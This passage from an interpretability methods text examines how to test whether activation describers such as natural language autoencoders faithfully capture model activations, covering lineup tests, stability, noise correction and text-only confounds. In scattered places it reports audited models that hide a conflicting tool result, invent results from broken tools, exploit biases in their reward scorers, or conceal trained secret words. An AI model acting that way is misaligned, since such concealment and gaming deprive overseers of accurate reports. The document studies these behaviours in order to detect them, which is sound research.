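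Rewording the true account removed nearly all the gain of the reconstructor and the probe, so their gains had apparently come from its original wording rather than its claims. The language model's gain stayed at 12%, which suggests that the descriptions contain a little of the relevant detail. However, with 96 conversations, the differences between these readers on reworded accounts were not statistically significant.

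Gemma's descriptions were somewhat better. The language model gained 26% from them with the original wording and 25% with the reworded accounts, still far less than it gained from the conversations. An activation oracle for Gemma, given a generic request to describe the text, did no better than the NLA, with a gain of 19%. This is not a fair test of oracles, which normally receive specific questions.

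A reader that ignored the descriptions would also have scored low. To check for this, Denamganaï added a sentence with an invented word only to the true account and mentioned the same word next to the description. The language model then scored 0.976, so it was using the text it was given. A private code between the two halves of the NLA can't explain the failure either, because the reconstructor from Gemma's NLA did about as well with Qwen's descriptions against close rivals as Qwen's own reconstructor did.

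The results for the conversation are near-perfect partly by design, because a judge that had read the conversation confirmed that every rival was false. They show that the lineups can be solved from the conversation, but not that a describer could solve them from one activation, which may lack the necessary detail. The linear probe, trained to predict a text encoder's vector for the conversation, gained 17.3%, while the encoder's exact vector gained 80.8%. Little of the distinguishing content is therefore easy to read from the activation, though a probe trained for one specific question might find more.

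### A difference that the vectors contain and the descriptions omit

In a second experiment, Denamganaï examined a difference that the activations demonstrably contain. The two models answered multiple-choice questions with a single letter, with and without a hint such as a professor's opinion that the answer is D. In some cases the hint changed the model's answer, while in the control cases the same kind of hint pointed to the answer the model also gave without it. The two kinds of prompt look alike, so only the run without the hint shows whether the hint changed the answer.

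A linear probe distinguished the two kinds of activation. On MMLU, a general-knowledge test, it ranked a randomly chosen pair correctly 73% of the time for Qwen and 87% for Gemma. On a second set of questions, the figures were 72% and 76%. Yet none of the 465 descriptions for Qwen or the 630 for Gemma mentioned a hint. They described the question, its topic and the moment of answering. No reader of the descriptions gained more than 8% after Denamganaï removed a shortcut.

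The shortcut was to use the correct answers. Hints that changed the model's answer always pointed to a wrong option, while the control hints pointed to the model's own answer, which was usually right. A reader could therefore score well by guessing that every wrong hint had changed the answer, without learning anything about the model. When the test included only wrong hints, this strategy performed at chance.

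This is stronger evidence against the describers than the result with close rivals, because here the information was easy to extract from the vector. It covers only one position in the text, so a description of a neighbouring token might still have mentioned the hint. But someone who compared the descriptions at that position would have concluded that the model was in the same state in both cases.

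### Clauses that identify and clauses that characterise

Šekrst and Geld's number-plate argument may explain this pattern. They apply it to single clauses, some of which identify an activation while others characterise what it does. In their example, one clause says that a state responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and another says that the model is deciding to soften bad news. A reconstructor may need only the first. If so, replacing the second with a false account of the state's purpose would change the score only to the extent that the new wording changed the rebuilt vector.

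Šekrst and Geld ran no experiment of their own but rely on a test by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, who deleted single claims from NLA descriptions and measured how much reconstruction worsened. Deleting a true claim worsened it more than deleting a false one, but among false claims, deleting one related to the passage worsened it more than deleting an unrelated one. Šekrst and Geld conclude that the reconstructor responds to how close a claim is to the subject, and to truth only because true claims tend to be closest.

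The deletion test supports this only weakly, because both trends were noisy and all the deleted claims were about the input text, not the model's processing. Denamganaï's experiments provide more direct evidence. Descriptions that stay close to the subject would pick out the right conversation but fail when the alternatives were on the same subject, and this is what happened. Such descriptions would also describe the question and leave out the role of the hint.

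If the cause is that training never compares one account with another, the natural remedy is to add that comparison. Denamganaï proposes adding a term to NLA training that rewards descriptions for favouring true accounts over close rivals. It is not yet known whether this would make descriptions more precise or only suit them to the rivals used in training.

### Describing the difference between two activations

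A researcher can also subtract one activation from the other and describe the difference, instead of comparing two descriptions. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* tests whether NLAs can describe these differences, although they are trained only on single activations.

It begins with word analogies. For example, the activation for "king" minus that for "man" plus that for "woman" should produce a description that includes "queen". Across 30,176 such combinations and four language models, 80 to 87% of the descriptions included the expected word when the activations came from the words' own positions. The descriptions almost never included the subtracted word, but they often included the two added words.

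The describer might have reached "queen" by association with "woman", without using the rest of the sum. Two controls provide evidence against this. Descriptions that mentioned neither of the added words named the target even more often, in 91 to 95% of cases. Where descriptions of the third word alone never named the target, descriptions of the combined vector still did in 77 to 82% of cases. Arithmetic on the vectors is therefore reflected in the descriptions, at least for single words with a well-known relation.

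Analogies are an easier case for the NLA, though, because adding two activations and subtracting one keeps the part that all activations share. Simply subtracting one activation from another cancels that part, so the result is unlike anything the NLA received in training.

The harder test used copies of the models fine-tuned to conceal a secret word, 20 for each of the four models. Each copy and its original received the same neutral prompt, and the NLA described the difference between their activations. It named the secret word for most of the copies. It did best on activations from the fixed text before the user's prompt, which don't depend on what the user asks. Further training, with a bonus for naming the right word, raised the share of descriptions that named it for unfamiliar copies from 9.2% to 35.8% for Qwen, but only from 5.9% to 10.0% for Gemma-3-12B.

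Broader changes were harder to recover. An automated auditor examined three copies of Qwen trained to give harmful advice and was graded on its account of the training. Its average grade was 2.67 out of 5 when it read the NLA descriptions, 3.18 when it used an activation oracle, and 1.80 when it questioned the models without access to activations. Most NLA descriptions began by labeling the genre and format, for example as a blog-style article, and the auditor mistook these recurring labels for the main finding. Only some of the descriptions mentioned the subject of the training, and only in passing.

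Describing the difference between two activations directly can reveal a contrast too small to affect their separate descriptions. This is also risky, because the NLA rescales every vector to a standard length before describing it, so the text can't show whether the difference was trivial or large. Every description of a difference should therefore be reported with the size of that difference, for example as a fraction of the usual spread between activations.

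### Invented differences

A describer can lower its collision rate by adding random details to every description, which makes the texts less alike. A test that only rewards differences would count this as an improvement. An evaluation therefore needs a separate measure of how often nearly identical vectors get descriptions that differ for no reason.

The closest published evidence comes from the models with secret words, for which *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* checked how often each copy's descriptions mentioned the other copies' secret words. Most words were rarely mentioned in this way, but "book" appeared in 40% of Qwen's descriptions for copies with a different secret word. An auditor who saw it once might report a difference that didn't exist. Even if "book" appeared in every description for the copy that concealed it, one mention would multiply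 the odds that it was the secret word by only 2.5. A word that appears in 36% of the right descriptions and 2% of the others would multiply them by 18. Claims about a difference should be compared with the claims the same describer makes about unrelated differences, just as scores should be compared with a floor.

For ordinary descriptions, a simple first measure is the collision rate in reverse, which is the share of the closest 1% of vector pairs that fall in the bottom tenth for description similarity. Chance again gives 10%, and a good describer should be far below it. This measure might catch cases like a pair of features in *SAEExplainer* that respond to "has" and "have" and whose decoder vectors lie close together. Neuronpedia's default labels describe one as phrases about possession or ownership and the other as instances of the word "have", which suggests that the features differ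 in kind when they differ mainly in verb form.

A high count doesn't prove that the describer invented the differences, because close vectors can differ in a small component that matters a great deal to the model. A matching test helps separate the two cases. A reader sees the two descriptions and the two source texts in random order and decides which belongs to which. Guessing gives 50%, and with 200 pairs, results between about 43% and 57% are compatible with guessing. If the descriptions of close pairs differ clearly but readers match them no better than chance, the stated differences are probably invented, though they might instead concern something in the model's processing that no source text would reveal, as with the hint.

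A more controlled method is to create the near-identical pair by adding a random vector to an activation, small enough to leave the model's output practically unchanged. The describer then writes about both versions. It also describes the original activation a second time to provide a baseline, since sampling alone can change the wording and even the claims. If the descriptions of the original and altered activations differ more than the two descriptions of the original, the describer has treated noise as meaningful. Repeating this with larger random vectors shows how far an activation can move before its description starts to change, which gives a rough lower limit on the differences that readers should take seriously.

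## Repeating the procedure to measure stability

A describer seldom writes the same text twice for one activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues and Bazzani and Mossing both sample descriptions at temperature 1, which means that the describer draws each token at random according to the probabilities it has computed. After a single run, a researcher can't tell whether a detail in a description, or a difference between two scores, would appear again. Several parts of the procedure can vary, and repeating each one answers a different question:

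| What changes | What stays the same | What the repetition tests |
|---|---|---|
| The sampled text | Describer, prompt and vectors | Random variation in the writing |
| The wording of the prompt | Describer and vectors | Dependence on how the request is phrased |
| The training seed | Training recipe and vectors | Whether another describer built the same way would agree |
| The describer | Vectors and text encoder | Dependence on one method or model |
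| The text encoder | Descriptions | Dependence on one way of measuring distance between texts |
| The items | Everything else | Whether the score holds outside the sample |

Rewording a question tests stability only if the new wording asks for the same thing. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that rewording a question shifted their oracles' scores by up to 10%, but one of their pairs was "Why did the assistant answer with this?" and "Did the assistant answer this way out of ethical concern?" The second question suggests an answer, so part of the shift may come from the hint. Bazzani and Mossing had the language model Qwen3-8B guess facts such as a blogger's age group, either from the blog post or from NLA descriptions of its activations, and compared the two using 32 wordings. Guesses from the descriptions were more accurate under almost every wording, which is much better evidence than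 a result from one prompt.

For feature labels, the example passages can vary too. *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) tests this with a bootstrap. It builds new collections by drawing passages at random, with replacement, from the original collection, then labels the neuron again from each one and reports how often each label comes up. This works when the labels come from a fixed list. With free text, the researcher first has to group labels that mean the same thing, such as "legal clauses" and "contract language".

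Bootstrapping the items of a structure correlation needs more care because the same item can be drawn more than once. A bootstrap sample of 100 items contains about 50 pairs of identical items, which are at distance 0 in both tables. In an earlier example, that many near-duplicate pairs raised a correlation from zero to 0.44. The researcher should drop these pairs or draw new items.

### Separating the sources of variation

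Suppose the description distances from two runs of one describer correlate at 0.70, while those from two describers trained with different seeds correlate at 0.55. If the sources of variation are independent and additive, 55% of the variance in the distances is common to all describers trained this way, 15% is specific to one trained describer, and 30% is sampling noise. Averaging over more texts from the same describer reduces only the sampling noise.

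The same applies to the error of a score. If a researcher trains S describers and runs each one R times, the variance of the average score is

A/S + B/(S × R)

where A is the variance between trained describers and B the variance between runs of one describer. Let the standard deviations be 0.04 between describers and 0.02 between runs. Twelve runs of one describer leave a standard error of 0.040, four runs of each of three describers leave 0.024, and one run of each of twelve leaves 0.013.

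Bazzani and Mossing had this problem with one of their evaluations. They gave Qwen3-8B clerical tasks that it couldn't complete because a tool was broken, and kept the cases in which the model invented a result without admitting it. They then checked whether the NLA descriptions revealed the invention. With 48 descriptions per case, sampling noise should have been small, but the results still varied too much between training seeds for them to use the evaluation to compare NLA recipes. They did use it to test the effect of averaging activations over longer stretches of text, since that comparison can be made within each trained NLA.

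Matching the comparisons in this way removes much of the seed variation, but a researcher should still show the result from every seed. Bazzani and Mossing plot each seed as a dot beside their error bars for differences between NLAs, because the error bars cover only the choice of evaluation items. Three seeds are enough to reveal a serious instability but too few to measure it well. With three seeds, a 95% interval around the average extends about 2.5 standard deviations to either side, compared with 1.2 for five.

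Suvorikova and colleagues measured the error from SAE seeds and from the choice of documents. They compared five SAEs in ten pairs. Because the pairs share SAEs, they are not independent, so the researchers used a jackknife, recomputing the result with one SAE left out each time. For the difference in mismatch between family stories and animal stories, the standard error was 0.0038 from the seeds and 0.0018 from the documents. The 95% interval ran from 0.023 to 0.030 when it allowed only for documents, and from 0.016 to 0.037 when it allowed for seeds. With 20 SAEs, an interval covering both sources narrowed to between 0.022 and 0.031. Distances that share an item are not independent either, so a researcher can apply the same method to a structure correlation by leaving out one item at a time, with all its distances.

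The choice of items sometimes affects a score more than the seed does. *SAEExplainer* trained its describer four times, each time on a new selection of features, and scored all four versions on the same 100 features. One score was 78%, 79%, 75% and 78% across the four runs, a standard deviation of 1.7 points. But with only 100 features, a score near 77% has a standard error of about 4 points from the choice of features alone. The four runs show that training is repeatable, but they give little information about how the describer would do on other features.

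### Stable wording, stable meaning and stable structure

Translating every description into French should largely preserve the claims and the distances between descriptions. It changes nearly all the words, however, so the descriptions would look completely unstable if stability were measured by word overlap. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues translated NLA descriptions, paraphrased them and shuffled their bullet points, and reconstruction became only slightly worse. They did not compare distance matrices, but if a reconstructor places the translated texts close to where it placed the originals, the distances between them must also be similar.

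The distance matrix can even stay the same when the meaning changes. Suppose a text encoder places the descriptions of the three films from the first chapter at (3, 4), (4, 3) and (−4, 3). A second describer writes different texts, which the encoder places at (−4, 3), (−3, 4) and (−3, −4). The pairwise cosine distances are 0.04, 1 and 1.28 both times, so the similarity structure is perfectly stable, even though the two descriptions of each film have a cosine similarity of 0. This could happen if the second describer consistently mistook one genre for another.

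The opposite can happen among close neighbours. Take a group of similar passages in which two descriptions of the same passage are on average 0.05 apart. This seems very stable. But if descriptions of different passages in the group are on average only 0.06 apart, most of that distance is noise too. For text vectors of length one with independent noise, the expected distance between two descriptions is

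real distance + average of the two items' repeat distances

so only 0.01 of the 0.06 reflects a difference between the passages. The order of the distances within the group will then be largely random, even though each description keeps its meaning from run to run.

If every item has the same amount of noise, this bias adds the same amount to every distance and doesn't affect their expected order. Items with more erratic descriptions than others will seem further from everything else. *Comparing representational geometries using whitened unbiased-distance-matrix similarity* (2020) recommends cross-validation to remove the bias. With two runs, the researcher subtracts one item's text vector from the other's in each run, then takes half the dot product of the two differences. Noise that is independent between runs cancels on average, although individual estimates become more variable.

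### How noise lowers a correlation

Random variation in the descriptions makes a structure correlation smaller than it would otherwise be. The relationship is

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of description distances × reliability of representation distances)

Reliability is the share of the variance in a set of distances that recurs when the measurement is repeated. The correlation between the distances from two independent runs is an estimate of this share.

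Suppose the observed correlation is 0.45 and the reliability of the description distances is 0.70. A fixed model produces practically the same activation each time it reads the same text, so the reliability of the representation distances is 1. The corrected correlation is 0.45/√0.70, or 0.54. The square root appears because the noise increases the standard deviation of the description distances by a factor of 1/√0.70, or about 1.2, but doesn't change their covariance with the representation distances.

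The correction depends on what the researcher counts as noise. If the conclusion is about the training recipe rather than one trained describer, differences between seeds also count as noise. With the figure of 0.55 from the earlier example, the corrected correlation then becomes 0.61.

Averaging the distance tables from several runs reduces the noise directly. If one run has reliability r, the Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of the average of k runs:

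k r / (1 + (k − 1) r)

Averaging five runs raises the reliability from 0.70 to 0.92 and the expected correlation from 0.45 to 0.52. Running all five is better where the budget allows, because the correlation is then measured rather than extrapolated.

*Vision Models Predict Urban Scene Appraisal with Limited Neural Alignment* (2026) applied the formula and the correction to distances between people's brain responses. The distances from two halves of the group correlated at 0.578, which implies a reliability of 0.732 for the whole group. The brain-response distances correlated with those of the image model DINOv2 at 0.390 before correction and 0.456 after.

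The correction assumes that the noise in each set of distances is unrelated to the true distances and independent of the noise in the other set. Feature labels can violate the independence assumption. If the labels and the activation similarities come from the same small collection of passages, quirks of those passages affect both and can raise the observed correlation, which the correction then raises further. Distances that share an item also share its noise, so the reliability estimate is much less certain than one would expect from the number of pairs. The formula is exact only for ordinary correlations and is approximate for rank correlations.

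The correction does not remove errors that recur in every run, because it counts them as reliable. It can also produce impossible values. An observed correlation of 0.70 with a reliability of 0.40 gives 1.11, which means that an assumption is wrong or that the reliability estimate is too uncertain. Even a sound correction describes the average of infinitely many runs, while a person usually reads one description. The uncorrected 0.45 better reflects what that person gets, so both figures belong in the results.

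### The ceiling on a score

If the reliability is 0.70, a describer whose average distances matched the activations perfectly would still have an expected correlation of only √0.70, or about 0.84. This limit is called the noise ceiling. *Topological Representational Similarity Analysis in Brains and Beyond* (2024) explains that a score below the ceiling leaves room for a better model, but better data are needed when a score reaches a low ceiling. For descriptions, this usually means more runs per item.

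Neuroscientists often estimate the ceiling from differences between people. Bavaresco and colleagues correlated each participant's distance table with the average over all participants for an upper bound, and with the average over the others for a lower bound. A researcher can compute the same bounds from repeated runs of a describer. But the upper bound compares each table partly with itself, so even n tables of pure noise would give a correlation of about 1/√n. *Vision Models Predict Urban Scene Appraisal with Limited Neural Alignment* gives this value as 0.128 for its 61 participants. For five runs it would be 0.45, which could easily be mistaken for real agreement. The lower bound doesn't have this flaw, but it tends to be too low because it averages fewer tables.

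*Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores* (2026) describes two other common estimates. One correlates the averages of two halves of the repetitions and applies the Spearman–Brown formula, as above. The other treats each value's variance across repetitions as noise and subtracts it from the total variance. Both assume that every repetition is the same signal plus independent noise. Five samples from one describer with one prompt don't meet this assumption if the prompt introduces an error, because all five share the error and it is counted as signal.

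Noise can also explain the gap between Simkova and colleagues' correlations for single people (0.161) and for the average of 63 people (0.781). If both kinds of arrangement were equally reliable and people differed only by independent noise, a reliability of about 0.19 for one person and a true correlation of about 0.83 would produce both figures.

### Repeated prompting and running averages

Alshomary and colleagues, whose style features partly followed the structure of an authorship embedding, also tested whether their describer gave repeatable results. They prompted Llama-3-8B up to 25 times with documents by the same author, each time choosing the instruction at random from 20 paraphrases. After each round, they counted how often each style feature occurred, averaged the frequencies over all rounds so far, and measured how much the average had changed since the previous round. The change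 was smallest after about 20 rounds, and they concluded that the descriptions were consistent.

A running average stabilizes whether or not the individual rounds agree. In round t, it moves by the difference between the new result and the old average, divided by t. If the rounds are independent draws from any fixed distribution, however wide, the expected squared movement is about 190 times smaller in round 20 than in round 2. Convergence therefore shows that one more round would hardly change an average over 20 rounds, but it doesn't show that any two rounds resemble each other. Comparing the average of ten rounds with the average of ten others would be more informative, especially alongside the same comparison between different authors.

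The test also can't separate sampling noise from the effect of wording, because the instruction was chosen at random. The main experiments used a single round of prompting because of the cost, so the stability of a 20-round average doesn't show that their results are stable.

### Retrained features and different describers

Retraining an SAE from another seed can change the representations as well as the descriptions, because the new SAE may learn different features of the same model. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) matched feature directions between SAEs of equal size and found a counterpart for 91.8% of features in SAEs with 512 features, 87.0% in those with 4,096 and 54.5% in those with 32,768. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, reports that often fewer than 50% of features persist across seeds, though broader groups of related features may be more consistent.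 The reliability of the representation distances is therefore 1 for a study of one particular SAE, but lower for conclusions about the underlying model.

Comparing distance tables from two SAEs requires matching their features and leaving out those without a counterpart. This can bias the result, because the omitted features get different labels from the matched ones. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026), the word "substring" appeared in 38.9% of explanations for unstable features but only 11.3% for stable ones, while "phrase" appeared in 4.1% for unstable features and 32.0% for stable ones. A stability score for matched features is therefore weak evidence of how stable the labels for spelling patterns are.

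A different describer may disagree with the original because it is worse rather than because the vector is ambiguous. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (first released in November 2025), Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained several language models to describe vectors from Llama-3.1-8B, using existing labels of SAE features as training texts. They scored each description of a full activation by having a separate model predict from it how strongly the vector would respond to various texts, then correlating the predictions with the real responses. For SAE features held out of training, a judge compared the new labels with the existing ones.

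| Describer | Similarity of its activations to the target's | Score on full activations | Judged match on SAE features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B (the target itself) | – | 49.7 | 76.2 |
| Llama-3-8B | 96.6% | 49.3 | 77.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 85.3% | 46.9 | 77.1 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, after aligning its activations | 21.5% | 33.8 | 74.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.1% | 21.1 | 70.3 |

Similarity to the target mattered more than size. Without the alignment step, the 70-billion-parameter model scored only 12.6 on full activations. But when the target was Gemma-2-9B, its instruction-tuned version matched the existing SAE labels better than the target itself did, at 57.1 against 43.5. The table also shows much smaller differences between describers on SAE features, so how far apart they seem depends on the choice of vectors. Disagreement with a describer built from an unrelated model is therefore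 weak evidence against a description. Agreement between these describers is also weaker evidence than it looks, because they all learned from the same labels.

Those labels also limit how high the judged scores can be. Li, Guo and colleagues examined 100 descriptions that the judge had scored zero and traced about 44% to faulty or ambiguous labels and 11% to mistakes by the judge. Only about 28% were plain errors by the describer, and the rest involved features that were active too rarely to describe well. Running the judge again would not have revealed the faulty labels.

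### Claims that recur at neighbouring tokens

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that recurring NLA claims are more often true, but they compared neighbouring tokens rather than sampling one activation repeatedly. Each token has its own vector, so a claim may disappear because the describer's output varies or because the model's state has changed.

In one audit, Claude Opus 4.6 received an arithmetic problem with the answer 491 and a tool that researchers had rigged to return 492. It reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. The NLA descriptions referred to deception at the token where the model gave its answer, but not at the tokens before it. The researchers therefore concluded that the model had registered the discrepancy, not that it had planned to deceive.

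Keeping only recurring claims would also discard some true ones. Bazzani and Mossing applied NLAs to models trained to conceal a secret word, and the descriptions mentioned the word far more often at the start of the model's reply than anywhere else. By contrast, when Qwen3-8B had invented a result, the descriptions were about equally likely to mention the invention at any token in the invented passage. Sampling the same token ten times helps with brief signals, because a claim in nine of the ten descriptions is stable for that vector even if it is absent one token later. A claim that appears only once may be an accident of sampling.

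### Stable descriptions that are wrong

Gan, Zikry and Allen (2025), in *Are machine learning interpretations reliable?*, treat stability as a prerequisite for trusting an interpretation. They repeatedly changed the training data of models for tabular data and found that the interpretations were often less stable than the predictions. More accurate models didn't have more stable interpretations. Stability isn't sufficient for trust, however, because a claim that appears in every run may still be false.

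If a describer writes "the passage is about cooking" for every activation, its texts will match perfectly across two runs even though they are usually wrong. Checking the reliability of the distances between descriptions exposes this problem. The distances are all zero, so their correlation between runs is undefined. If the wording varies a little at random, the reliability is close to zero.

Lowering the temperature to zero also makes a describer look stable, because it then always picks the most probable token. In an example from Bazzani and Mossing, a notice about Korean language courses mentions Cornell gift cards, but the NLA's description names UC Berkeley and Loyola Chicago. The NLA would make the same guess in every run at temperature zero, whereas further runs at temperature 1 might name other universities, and the reader could then see that the name is unreliable.

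A measure can be highly reliable without being valid. In *Evaluating Readability and Faithfulness of Concept-based Explanations*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2024) tested measures of how easily people can understand what a learned concept stands for. They computed each measure twice for the same concepts and required a correlation of at least 0.9 between the two sets of results. A score based on a language model failed because the model's answers varied, while the automatic measures passed because they involve no randomness. One automatic measure used the straight-line distance between embeddings of the words that activated a concept most. It was also consistent across different subsets of the data (0.98), yet its correlation with human ratings was only 0.27, compared with 0.70 for the language-model score. Averaging several runs would make the language-model score more reliable, but it would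 not bring the distance-based measure closer to the human ratings.

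## Separating the representation's contribution from that of the input text

Descriptions can match a model's similarity structure even if the describer never receives a vector. Suppose a language model summarises 100 passages. Passages about tax law produce similar summaries and also similar activations in the model under study, so distances between summaries correlate with distances between activations because the text influences both. Repeating the procedure doesn't reveal this confound, because the text has the same effect in every run.

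SAE feature labels usually have this problem, since the labeller reads passages instead of vectors. An NLA or an activation oracle receives the vector but not the passage, so the text can influence the description only through the vector. The vector may still contain enough of the text for the describer to guess roughly what the passage said and describe that. *Building Better Activation Oracles* calls this text inversion. A reader then learns what the passage was about, which they could have learned by reading it, but little about what the model did with it.

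Fraser-Taliente and colleagues considered the risk that an NLA would simply copy its input. They found that descriptions sometimes quote the passage word for word. The NLA could not copy every passage in full, because they limited descriptions to under 500 tokens and some passages were longer. They also concede that a language model given the full input would probably score high on all five tests they used to check whether descriptions become more informative during training.

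### Answering from reconstructed text

In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026) tested how far text inversion could explain a describer's success. They call information privileged if a model's internal states reveal it but prompting the model does not. They studied two describers, LIT and Patchscopes. LIT is trained much like an activation oracle and uses the activations of all the tokens in a prompt. Patchscopes needs no training and inserts a single activation into a copy of the model.

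The questions concerned six kinds of fact, such as which currency a country uses or which company makes a product. Llama-3.1-8B was both the model under study and the describer. The test had three steps:

1. Train a separate model to turn activations back into the text that produced them, using 8.8 million passages from a search dataset.
2. Reconstruct the text of each test prompt from its activations, and give the reconstruction and the question to an ordinary copy of Llama that receives no activations.
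3. Compare its accuracy with that of the describer.

These are the average accuracies over the six kinds of fact:

| What the answering model received | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The original text | 0.64 |
| All activations from one layer (LIT) | 0.64 |
| Text reconstructed from all activations | 0.64 |
| One activation (Patchscopes, any of 32 answers may be right) | 0.38 |
| Text reconstructed from one activation | 0.31 |
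| One activation (Patchscopes, a single answer) | 0.10 |

Reconstructions from all the activations were almost perfect, scoring 95 out of 100 on BLEU, a measure of word overlap. The best score with one activation was 13. For example, "after moving into Pizza Hut Park in 2005" became "after moving to the Emirates Stadium in 2005".

The equal scores show that the questions could be answered from the text alone, but not that LIT worked by inversion, because a describer that read the answer directly from the activations could have scored the same. LIT scored higher than the original text on athletes' positions, at 0.66 against 0.59. Some of that gap may be due to brevity, since an answer counted only if it appeared within the first 20 tokens.

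To find out where LIT's answers came from, Li and colleagues trained the target model on biographies of invented people and then gave it prompts containing only a person's name. When the biographies matched what the names suggested, LIT named the right country for 72% of people. Its accuracy fell to 3% when they shuffled the attributes among the people, and to zero when they used made-up attributes. LIT had apparently guessed the country from the name. Such guesses could still produce a high structure correlation, because people with similar names would get similar vectors and similar guesses.

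They also ran the test in reverse, teaching the made-up attributes to the describer but not to the target. The activations then couldn't contain the answers, but LIT was still right 12% to 45% of the time, depending on the attribute. Each attribute had at most ten possible values, so guessing would be right at least about 10% of the time. The lower scores are therefore weak evidence that the describer used its own knowledge, but the 45% score is hard to explain otherwise.

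The describers may have done poorly on made-up attributes partly because the activations didn't contain them in an accessible form. In a later version of the test, a linear probe recovered only 18% to 38% of the attributes. Karvonen and colleagues repeated the test with activation oracles, which recovered some of the learned facts from prompts containing only a name. All their trained oracles did better than Patchscopes. Describers can therefore report some information that isn't in the input text, but this has to be shown for each describer.

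The describer's own knowledge also complicates one of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' audits. The audited model had learned from a fictitious Oxford study that the systems used to score its answers had certain biases, and it exploited them. NLA descriptions sometimes named the study. But the researchers had built the NLA from the audited model, so the describer's weights also contained knowledge of the study. The descriptions were still useful to the auditor, who wanted to know what the model had learned, but they are weaker evidence that any particular activation encoded the study. One could check by running the same NLA on activations from a copy of the model that had never learned about the study.

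### Which claim each control tests

A high structure correlation could support several different claims, and each control bears on only one of them:

| Control | Claim it tests |
|---|---|
| Descriptions written from the text alone | Getting descriptions that fit this well requires the vectors |
| Partial correlation with text distances held fixed | The descriptions follow differences between vectors that the text distances don't predict |
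| Vectors from an untrained model | The match depends on what the model has learned |
| Vectors from a different trained model | The match is specific to this model |
| A different activation, with everything else unchanged | The output depends on the vector |
| The same text in altered copies of the model | The descriptions respond to changes in the model |

### Descriptions written from the text alone

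For the text-only baseline, a language model reads each passage up to the token in question and writes a description in the same format and length as the describer's. The researcher then computes the structure correlation for both sets of descriptions. If the describer scores 0.60 and the baseline 0.58, someone who wants descriptions that preserve the activations' similarity structure could get nearly the same result without an NLA.

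A text-only baseline can score higher even when the describer uses the activations, because the baseline has the whole passage and one activation may contain only part of it. Text reconstructed from the activation, as in Li and colleagues' test, makes a fairer comparison because it is also limited to what the activation contains.

Whether an oracle outperforms a model that reads the input text can also depend on how many activations the oracle receives. *Building Better Activation Oracles* asked an oracle why the language model Qwen3-8B was about to backtrack in its reasoning. The oracle averaged 1.26 out of 5 with only the last activation and 2.10 with the last 50. Only the 50-activation score was higher than that of Qwen3-8B itself when it answered the same question from the full text.

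It also helps to choose items whose answers can't be determined from the text alone. To train their oracles, the same researchers had a language model cut a chain of reasoning in two and write a question about the second part. The question had to be hard to answer from the text of the first part but plausibly answerable from the activations for that part. A structure test could similarly include pairs of passages that look alike but lead the model to behave differently. Denamganaï's prompts with hints are one example, since the hint changed the model's answer in only some cases.

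### Holding the text distances fixed

Cui, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks*, showed how strongly shared inputs can affect a comparison. They made two copies of an image classifier and added so much random noise to each copy's weights that the two had nothing useful in common. On 20 images, the first layers of the noisy copies had a CKA of 0.99, higher than the 0.95 between the original classifier and a version fine-tuned on similar images. The noisy copies scored so high because images that looked alike had similar vectors in every network, even the ones that no longer worked.

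One way to remove the input's contribution is to subtract the best-fitting multiple of the input similarity table from each network's similarity table, then compare what remains. In one test, this lowered the similarity score between two random networks to 0.43 and between two working networks to 0.72, so the working pair correctly scored higher.

In a larger test, they checked how often each measure could tell 50 pairs of trained networks from random ones. The adjustment raised the structure correlation's average success rate over eight blocks of layers from 2% to 25% for random networks produced with noise, and from 15% to 26% for those produced by shuffling weights. All the successes came from the first three blocks. The adjustment may therefore matter less for NLAs, which usually read a layer about two thirds of the way through a model.

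For descriptions, the simplest version of this idea is a partial correlation. The researcher encodes the input texts, computes the distances between them, and calculates three correlations: a between representations and descriptions, b between representations and texts, and c between descriptions and texts. Then

partial correlation = (a − bc) / √((1 − b²)(1 − c²))

In a hypothetical example, a is 0.60, b is 0.70 and c is 0.80. If the text were the only link between the representations and the descriptions, we would expect a to be 0.70 × 0.80 = 0.56. It is only 0.04 higher, which gives a partial correlation of 0.04/√(0.51 × 0.36), or about 0.09. The text distances alone would predict nearly all the agreement between the representations and the descriptions.

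The partial correlation is sensitive to small errors in the three correlations used to compute it. If a were 0.55 instead of 0.60, the partial correlation would be −0.02. A researcher should therefore report its uncertainty, for example by recomputing it with each item left out in turn.

Inaccurate text distances make the partial correlation too high. Suppose the representations and descriptions are related only through the text, and the true text distances correlate at 0.80 with the representation distances and 0.90 with the description distances. The representation and description distances then correlate at 0.72. If the text encoder's distances correlate at only 0.80 with the true text distances and its errors are random, they will correlate at 0.64 with the representation distances and 0.72 with the description distances. Controlling for them leaves a partial correlation of 0.49, although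 the descriptions contain nothing beyond the text. Controlling for several text distances at once reduces this problem. One could cover the whole passage, another the last 20 tokens, and a third whether the final tokens are the same.

Using one encoder for both the texts and the descriptions can cause the opposite error, because the encoder's quirks affect both sets of distances and raise c. If switching to two unrelated encoders lowered c in the example from 0.80 to 0.70, the partial correlation would rise from 0.09 to 0.22.

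The partial correlation also includes a constant term when it fits the text distances, unlike Cui and colleagues' formula. Distances are all positive, so a fit without a constant can fail to remove each table's correlation with the text distances.

### Representations that encode their input

A language model has to represent its input to predict the next token, so a description that reports the input may be correct. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) treats text recovered from an activation as a legitimate account of what the activation contains. It uses text inversion, in which one model reconstructs the text from the activation without seeing any question, and a separate model answers questions from the reconstruction.

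A partial correlation that controls for text distances discards any structure the activations share with the input text. Suppose the activations encode only the topic of each passage and the descriptions always state it correctly, so the structure correlation is nearly perfect. If the text distances also reflect only the topic, they account for all of this agreement, and the partial correlation is around zero. That result doesn't show that the describer failed, because the descriptions state everything the activations encode.

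In the invented example, the 0.60 is the relevant figure for judging whether the descriptions preserve the similarity structure. The 0.09 is relevant for judging whether they reveal things that the passages don't, which is what an auditor looking for concealed reasoning needs to know. Reporting a, b and c along with the partial correlation lets readers judge both.

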